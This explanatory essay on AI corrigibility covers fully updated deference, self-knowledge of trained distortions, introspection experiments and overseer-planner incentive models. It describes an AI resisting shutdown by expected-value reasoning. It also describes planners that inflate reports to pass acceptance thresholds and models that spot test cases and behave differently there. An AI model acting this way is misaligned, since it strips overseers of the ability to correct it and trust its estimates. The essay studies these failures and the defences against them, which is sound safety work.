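The problem of fully updated deference is the objection that caution based on uncertainty ends when the uncertainty does. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley.

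Suppose an AI thinks that three goals are equally likely to be the right one. Acting on a guess is worth 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise, or 0.33 on average. Letting people switch it off and pursue the goal themselves is worth 0.60, because they know the goal but are less capable. If these were the only options, the AI would accept being switched off. But it could also stay on, watch people until it knows the goal, and then act. If the delay reduces the value by 0.05, this is worth 0.95. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off even before it has learned anything.

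Defenders reply that an AI which has correctly learned what people want no longer needs to defer, because it would refuse to be switched off only when switching it off would be a mistake by people's own standards. On this view, the real danger is that the AI gave no initial weight to people's true preferences, or misunderstands how their behaviour reveals them. This is again the exception to the merging theorem. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It would keep learning about colours, but nothing it learned would change its plan to make paperclips.

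This reply is sound, but it removes much of the reason for wanting an AI to defer to people. People want an off switch mainly in case the designers have made this kind of mistake. Critics of assistance games therefore think uncertainty is no substitute for correct initial beliefs. Some researchers answer that the AI may stay uncertain for a long time, and that people could use that time to improve its account of their preferences.

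In a forum debate, another defender argued that a good reasoner would notice when its hypotheses were missing something. Suppose an AI thinks there is a one in a billion chance that people will try to shut it down for good reasons, and then sees them try, obviously frightened and not confused. It should conclude that it has overlooked a possibility and look for new hypotheses. A person might well do this, but Bayes' rule only redistributes weight among hypotheses the agent already has. An AI might also explain the evidence away. If it is certain that someone loves vanilla ice cream, it may treat their request for chocolate as a mistake.

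The penalties used in offline learning have the same limit. With 10,000 trials, the simple penalty of 1.36/√n shrinks to 0.014, which is reasonable if more data has made the estimate more accurate. But if the records measure customers' satisfaction and the designer cares about their health, the estimate may be 0.20 too high no matter how many trials there are, and the penalty no longer covers the error.

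*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does not base deference on uncertainty. It gives the agent five objectives: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. They are weighted so that no gain on a lower-priority objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. The guarantees cover a single-round shutdown game and, with some allowance for learning errors, agents that act over many steps and create other agents. Because the agent is timid rather than pessimistic, learning more about the task gives it no reason to stop deferring, though the designer still has to specify deference correctly.

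### Would a capable agent notice?

A separate forum exchange concerned overconfident AI systems, but most of it applies equally to overly pessimistic ones. It began with the worry that an overconfident AI might build a more powerful system that seemed safe but was not. One participant objected that any AI capable enough to be dangerous would notice its overconfidence after a few mistakes and correct for it. General overconfidence is easy to detect and can be corrected by lowering every estimate.

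The same reasoning applies to a planner that subtracts 1 from every log-odds. If it keeps reporting a 46% chance of success for plans that succeed 70% of the time, the gap exceeds two standard errors after about 20 outcomes. An agent could then measure the planner's error on past cases and fit a correction, much as a designer would.

Others replied that a system can be very capable but poorly calibrated, as many successful people are. It may never make the effort to check its calibration in a certain field, or results there may be slow and expensive to get. One gave perhaps a 30% chance that the first dangerous AI systems will be much worse than people at learning from mistakes. Another pointed out that developers do not always fix even obvious faults in their models.

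The participants disagreed less than it first appeared. The objector accepted that an AI might remain overconfident in fields with little feedback, and said the objection concerned errors that affect all fields. The objector also assumed that future systems would learn continually from experience, which current language models mostly do not. A model whose weights stay fixed after training can detect an error in one conversation and repeat it in the next, unless it has a memory or its developers train it on the result. Continual learning would remove a general pessimistic shift much sooner than a distorted belief about an event that has never happened.

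## What happens when the model knows about the distortion

A planner trained to understate its plans' chances of success could find out about this distortion in three ways. Someone could tell it, for example in its instructions. It could read the designers' record of the distortion, either in the training data for its next version or through a web search. Or it could become able to describe the tendency just from being trained to have it. If the planner then offsets the distortion itself, the overseer will correct for it a second time, and the final estimate will be too high.

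A web search is especially hard to guard against because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model's version would still match the record, so code that skips the correction only on a mismatch would still apply it.

### Models that describe their own training

In 2025 Betley and co-authors fine-tuned language models on examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. None of the examples described the model as risk-seeking. When later asked about themselves, these models tended to call themselves risk-seeking, while models trained on cautious choices tended to call themselves risk-averse. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) notes that this could be because the models have some access to their own tendencies, or because the training taught them the description along with the behaviour.

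Very little training is enough for a model to describe its trained habit. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on open models using adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. The smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, changes one weight matrix by the product of two vectors. The researchers also tried a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. The table shows the share of answers in which the model correctly described its trained habit. In the last two rows, the habit was manipulating a user into saying a particular word.

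| Trained habit | Rank-1 adapter in one layer | Larger adapter in all layers | One steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking financial risks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% | 82% | 87% |
| Making the user say "ring" | 66% | 72% | 66% |
| Making the user say "spring" | 56% | 68% | 61% |

Since one vector is enough, the explanation may be simple. A constant push towards risk could change a model's answer about a gamble and its answer about itself in the same way, without the model examining anything. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, and a vector trained for one habit rarely produced a description of the other. A planner might therefore be able to describe its pessimism about database migrations but not its pessimism about hiring.

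To offset a distortion accurately, a model has to know its size as well as its direction. Plunkett and colleagues tested this kind of knowledge quantitatively. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices made by 100 imaginary agents, each choosing between two options that differed in five features. One agent, for instance, chose between flats by ceiling height, floor area and three other features. The researchers drew each feature's weight at random from −100 to 100, so common sense could not help the models guess it, and the weights never appeared in the training data.

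The fine-tuned models then reported how heavily they weighed each feature. Their reports correlated with the weights that their choices revealed at 0.54 (GPT-4o) and 0.50 (GPT-4o-mini), compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models. After further training on examples of correct reports for half of the agents, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75. This training also improved the models' reports about preferences that nobody had trained into them.

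A correlation of 0.54 explains 29% of the variation in the weights, and one of 0.75 explains 56%. With correlations in this range, a planner would usually estimate the direction of its own distortion correctly but often get the amount wrong.

### Descriptions that fit any AI

Later results are less impressive. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve models and model settings behaved on nine tests, such as whether they give up a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked each model to predict how often it would show each behaviour in different situations. Predictions made from a description alone had a correlation of only 0.04 with the model's behaviour. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24.

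The same models' answers about what "capable AI agents in general" would do predicted their behaviour just as well as their answers about themselves, with a correlation of 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, with a correlation of 0.35. Naming the model in the question consistently made the answers more flattering. On tests of harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear advantage over smaller models.

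Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models describe themselves largely based on what they have read about AI assistants. If so, a published record that one company's planner understates its chances could lead other companies' planners to describe themselves the same way. A planner that corrected for a distortion it didn't have would raise an accurate estimate of 70% to 86%, with no overseer involved.

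These results probably differ from Plunkett and colleagues' because the models had to report different things. The weight a model gives to ceiling height affects every answer about flats, so training can connect that weight to a description, whereas how often a model gives in to users is a pattern across many conversations that can't be seen in any single answer. A planner that subtracts 1 from every log-odds has a tendency of the first kind, but one that applies a false failure rate to only some plans is closer to the second.

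When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before it. A planner trained on the record of its own distortion could have the same problem.

A model can also follow a trained rule without being able to state it. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The share of ingredient lists that left out all five rose from 4% to about 90%. When asked to name ingredients that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid, the model named on average 0.16 of the five after training on example recipes and 0.07 after training by reward, down from 0.48 before training. Adding twenty examples in which the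 model listed its banned ingredients didn't help.

But the trained model could partly predict its own behaviour in specific cases. When asked which ingredients it would use in a particular dish, it correctly predicted 88% of its later choices to use or avoid an ingredient, compared with 77% for a guess based on how often it avoided each one. An overseer might learn more by asking a planner what it would report for a specific plan than by asking whether it is pessimistic.

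### Noticing a change from inside

Designers can also make a model cautious by altering its activations while it runs, as Zhang and colleagues did with risk aversion. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) examines whether a model could notice this. Lindsey recorded the activation pattern for a word such as "bread", added it to a Claude model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection, named the concept, and noticed the injection before mentioning the word.

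At the best strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Weak injections often went unnoticed, while very strong ones made the model ramble about the concept. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, and that they may have invented the details they gave about how an injection felt.

Models may detect more than they report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), removing the internal direction associated with refusing requests raised the open model Gemma 3 27B's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. The model lacked the ability to detect before its later training, part of which apparently also teaches models to deny having internal states. *Latent Introspection* (2026) likewise found signs of detection that faded in the final layers of several open models.

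Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this amounts to inspecting internal states. They added trials in which an unusual prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four open models often still reported an injection, even when told to distinguish the two cases. The models seemed to detect something odd without identifying its cause. A planner with that ability might detect interference but could not determine whether to raise its estimates or by how much.

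### From knowing to compensating

None of these experiments tested whether a model offsets a tendency it can describe. A model can describe itself as risk-seeking and still keep taking risks. To compensate, the planner needs a reasonable idea of the distortion's size, a way to recover the undistorted estimate, and some reason to do it.

Training may remove the second of these. It partly erased what Agarwal's models had learned about the ingredients other cooks use. Before training, 93% of their lists for a professional chef correctly included at least one of the five ingredients. That share fell to 36% after training on examples and 14% after training by reward. If training for pessimism similarly erased the accurate failure rate, a planner told about its distortion could not recover that rate. A fixed shift in log-odds would be easier to undo.

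The table shows what happens to a plan with an original estimate of 70% if the overseer keeps adding 1 to the log-odds.

| Amount the planner adds to its log-odds | Planner's report | Overseer's corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 79% |
| 1 | 70% | 86% |

The last row has the same effect as applying the correction twice, and the result is worse than with no distortion. With the earlier threshold of 80% and a loss of 4 units from failure, the system now carries out this plan, even though its expected value is 0.70 − 1.20 = −0.50 units.

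Irregular compensation is harder to correct for. If the planner restores the full amount half the time, the same 70% plan is sometimes reported as 46% and sometimes as 70%. An overseer who corrects for half the distortion by adding 0.5 to the log-odds gets 59% or 79%, both of which are wrong. A report of 46% could also describe either a 70% plan that the planner left alone or a 46% plan that it adjusted.

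### When the reward favours compensation

Ordinary training can make a model compensate for its distortion even if the model has no information about it. Suppose developers score a planner's reports against outcomes by squared error, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a plan that succeeds 70% of the time, a pessimistic report of 46% has an expected error of 0.27, while a report of 70% has an expected error of 0.21. Training therefore pushes the report up to 70% and removes the pessimism.

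The remedy is to apply the correction before scoring, so that the planner does best by leaving the distortion in place. The correction then turns a report of 46% into 70%, which gets the better score. If the planner restores 70% itself, the correction raises its report to 86%, which has an expected error of 0.237.

The problem is worse if the planner's reward depends on having its plans accepted. When a plan must pass a threshold, every understated chance can reduce the planner's reward, whereas a uniform distortion has no such effect on a planner that only ranks plans.

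Suppose an overseer adds 1 to each reported log-odds and accepts any plan that reaches 80%. The planner loses s² for adding s to a report and gains 0.25 if the plan is accepted. Adding up to 0.5 is worthwhile, so the planner raises the report for every plan between 71% and 80% just far enough to pass. These plans all look the same to the overseer, so no formula can separate them afterwards. A cluster of reports just above the cut-off is a useful warning sign of this behaviour.

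### An equilibrium in which nobody is fooled

The planner may keep exaggerating even when the overseer knows about it. Economists have found that exaggeration can continue under these conditions in company management and financial advice.

In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989), managers care partly about today's share price. They can raise this year's earnings by giving up larger earnings next year, for example by cutting spending on customer service. Investors can't see them do this, but they know about the incentive and discount the reported earnings by exactly the right amount. Managers still inflate earnings, a behavior economists call signal-jamming.

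Stein's formula illustrates the waste. Suppose the discount rate is 10%, managers expect to sell 20% of their shares, and an extra dollar of earnings this year raises investors' forecast for every later year by 30 cents. Managers then inflate this year's earnings until the last extra dollar takes $2.20 from next year's. If they ignored the share price, they would stop when it took $1.10.

A similar model works for the planner. Let s be the amount it secretly adds to its log-odds, and e the amount the overseer expects it to add. The overseer allows for e, so their final estimate is too high by s − e. Suppose the planner gains g for each unit by which that estimate is too high, and pays ½ks² for the adjustment, perhaps through penalties when checks reveal it. Its payoff is

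g(s − e) − ½ks².

The planner chooses s but can't change what the overseer already expects. Increasing s slightly gains the planner g per unit and loses it ks per unit, so its best choice is s = g/k. An overseer who works this out will expect s = g/k.

With g = 1 and k = 2, the planner adds 0.5. The documented distortion would turn an original estimate of 70% into 46%, but the planner reports 59%. The overseer expects this, adds only the remaining 0.5 and gets 70%. The table gives the planner's payoff in this case and three others.

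| | Overseer expects no adjustment | Overseer expects 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner adds nothing | 0 | −0.50 |
| Planner adds 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The planner does 0.25 better by adjusting, whatever the overseer expects. Yet it ends up with −0.25. It would get 0 if it never adjusted and the overseer trusted it not to. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. If a planner honestly reported 46% to a suspicious overseer, the overseer would value its plan at 59%, well below the true figure. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, finds the same effect in a more general model, where a truthful sender looks worse than they are because the receiver expects exaggeration.

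If training tries slightly different reports and reinforces those that earn more, the planner will tend to move towards s = g/k even without reasoning about the distortion.

The overseer in this example loses nothing, but only because they know g and k exactly and the planner adds the same amount to every report. If they still apply the documented correction of 1, they get 79%. If the planner gains more from some plans than others, for instance because larger plans earn more reward, the amount it adds varies and the overseer needs a different correction for each kind of plan.

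An upper limit on the scale causes another difficulty. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a higher report is always possible. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) proves that on such a scale inflated messages can still reveal everything to a reader who understands them. On a scale with a maximum, Kartik shows that some of the highest cases always end up with the same messages. For example, if checks are weak enough that the planner reports each log-odds 1 too high, a display that stops at 99% shows every plan above about 97% as 99%.

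Inflated reports also harm readers who don't expect them. Suppose a plan goes to two reviewers, and the planner's target is for their average log-odds to be 0.5 too high. The planner adds 1 to its report, which cancels the documented distortion, so a 70% plan is reported as 70%. One reviewer expects this and correctly leaves the figure at 70%, while the other adds the documented correction of 1 and raises it to 86%. Averaging their log-odds gives 79%, the planner's target. Kartik and colleagues prove that a sender facing such a mixed audience can get its preferred average response even though the informed readers are never deceived. One stage that relies on the old record can therefore skew the combined result even when the others adjust correctly.

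### Secrecy, openness and checks

The simplest response is to keep the distortion secret from the model by leaving it out of prompts, filtering records of it from training data and blocking it from search results. This may work for a weak model with a narrow distortion. Agarwal's recipe writer could hardly list its own banned ingredients, and a model that doesn't know about a distortion has no direct reason to offset it.

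But the distortion is hard to keep secret from the model. The overseers need the record, so many people may have copies, and the experiments on risky choices suggest that a model can learn of a distortion from training alone. Even if the secret is kept, rewards can remove the pessimism. Failures of secrecy are also hard to detect, because a planner that has found the record looks much like one that has become more optimistic for good reasons. Saltzer and Schroeder's objection to security that depends on a secret design applies here.

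Telling the model about the distortion works best when separate code applies it. The planner gives its most accurate estimate, the code subtracts 1, and the instructions truthfully explain that later stages add the caution. The planner then has no reason to compensate, provided its reward doesn't depend on acceptance.

If the distortion is trained into the weights, the designers can tell the planner how large it is, explain that the overseer already corrects it, and ask the planner not to adjust. This notice won't necessarily remove the distortion, since models have come to believe plausible claims even from documents labelled false. The designers can check easily by running the same few hundred plans with and without the notice and comparing the average log-odds the planner reports. If the averages match, the notice has probably done no harm. If the average is 1 higher with the notice, the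 planner has compensated in full, and the overseer should not add 1 when the notice is present.

Cooperation also requires the planner to believe the notice. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the overseer will add 1, so it restores 0.4 itself. When the overseer then adds the full 1, part of the double correction returns, and the 70% plan becomes 78%.

Repeated checks on cases with known answers are useful under either policy, because they measure the distortion that remains after any compensation, whatever caused it. They can also reduce the planner's incentive to adjust its reports. In the equilibrium above, suppose the designers check 5% of reports and penalise the planner by 20 times the square of any adjustment s. The expected penalty is s², which corresponds to k = 2, so the planner adds 0.5. Checking 10% of reports reduces this to 0.25. The adjustment never reaches zero as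 long as the planner gains from being believed too much, so removing that gain is better than relying on checks alone.

A planner that recognises a test case can report the documented distortion in that case and compensate in all others. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their own tests can't rule out this awareness. Drawing the test cases from real work makes them harder to recognise. The designers can also say openly that they check a random share of reports without saying which, as tax authorities do with audits. This keeps the planner uncertain without telling it anything false.

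### Whether to deceive a model about itself

Designers might go beyond hiding the record and deceive the model by teaching it something untrue. For example, they might train a pessimistic planner to believe that its estimates are accurate, or that its plans usually fail.

The best argument for misleading the model about the distortion is practical. A planner that believes its reports are accurate has less reason to adjust them, and a false belief about its own ability could make it cautious in situations that nobody listed in advance. Researchers also already mislead models for safety testing, since they can't stage a real disaster to see how a model behaves. In one version of its prompt, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* told the model that researchers injected concepts in 20% of trials, when the true rate was 50%. This small untruth helped show that the model's reports were not just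 a response to expectations.

Developers can also change what a model thinks it intended. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, put an out-of-place word into Claude Opus 4.1's reply, and the model later said it was an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional.

However, a model's false beliefs about itself can spread, like the false beliefs about gravity and drug trials. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained models to believe that they were incapable, and they answered "I don't know" about 7 to 16 percentage points more often on an unrelated task, although they knew just as much. An overseer can correct a low estimate by adding 1, but it can't recover an estimate from "I don't know". Models trained to believe that they were worthless became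 less likely to state a need, so a pessimistic planner with such a belief might not ask for information or time that it needed. The training did not make the models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

Deceiving a model also makes its statements about itself less useful as evidence. Plunkett and colleagues want to train models to explain their decisions accurately, partly so that people can discover dangerous motives. That aim would almost certainly conflict at some point with training the same model to believe something false about itself.

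Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, points out in *Being honest with AIs* that people control much of what an AI sees and remembers, and often test it on made-up scenarios. An AI would therefore be reasonable to doubt what people tell it. This matters if they later want to offer it a deal, such as a reward for revealing that its goals conflict with theirs. It matters equally for the notice asking a planner not to compensate, which is useless if the planner has learned that such notices are often false.

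*Being honest with AIs* proposes a policy of partial honesty that developers could keep, including a rule against deceiving AIs about deals. Developers would list the situations in which credible communication matters most, never lie in those situations, and never make an AI falsely believe that it was in one. Other test scenarios could continue much as before.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* writes out commitments of this kind for a developer it calls MAGMA and describes a dilemma in choosing them. If the developer promises too much, it may later regret a promise and break it, which would do the most damage in the area where it wanted to build trust. Promising too little may suggest that it won't make any further effort to be honest.

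Under such a policy, a designer could still train a planner to believe that 40% of migrations fail, but would not use a protected message to confirm that figure. If the planner asked through the protected channel whether anyone had distorted its estimates, the designer would have to tell the truth or openly decline to answer. The designer should test in advance whether the planner still reports 46% after hearing the truth.

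Developers often don't need to deceive the model about itself, because separate code or a higher threshold can supply the caution. Even a trained self-description need not be false. Dhoot and colleagues trained models on statements such as "I am risk-averse", which become true to the extent that the training works.
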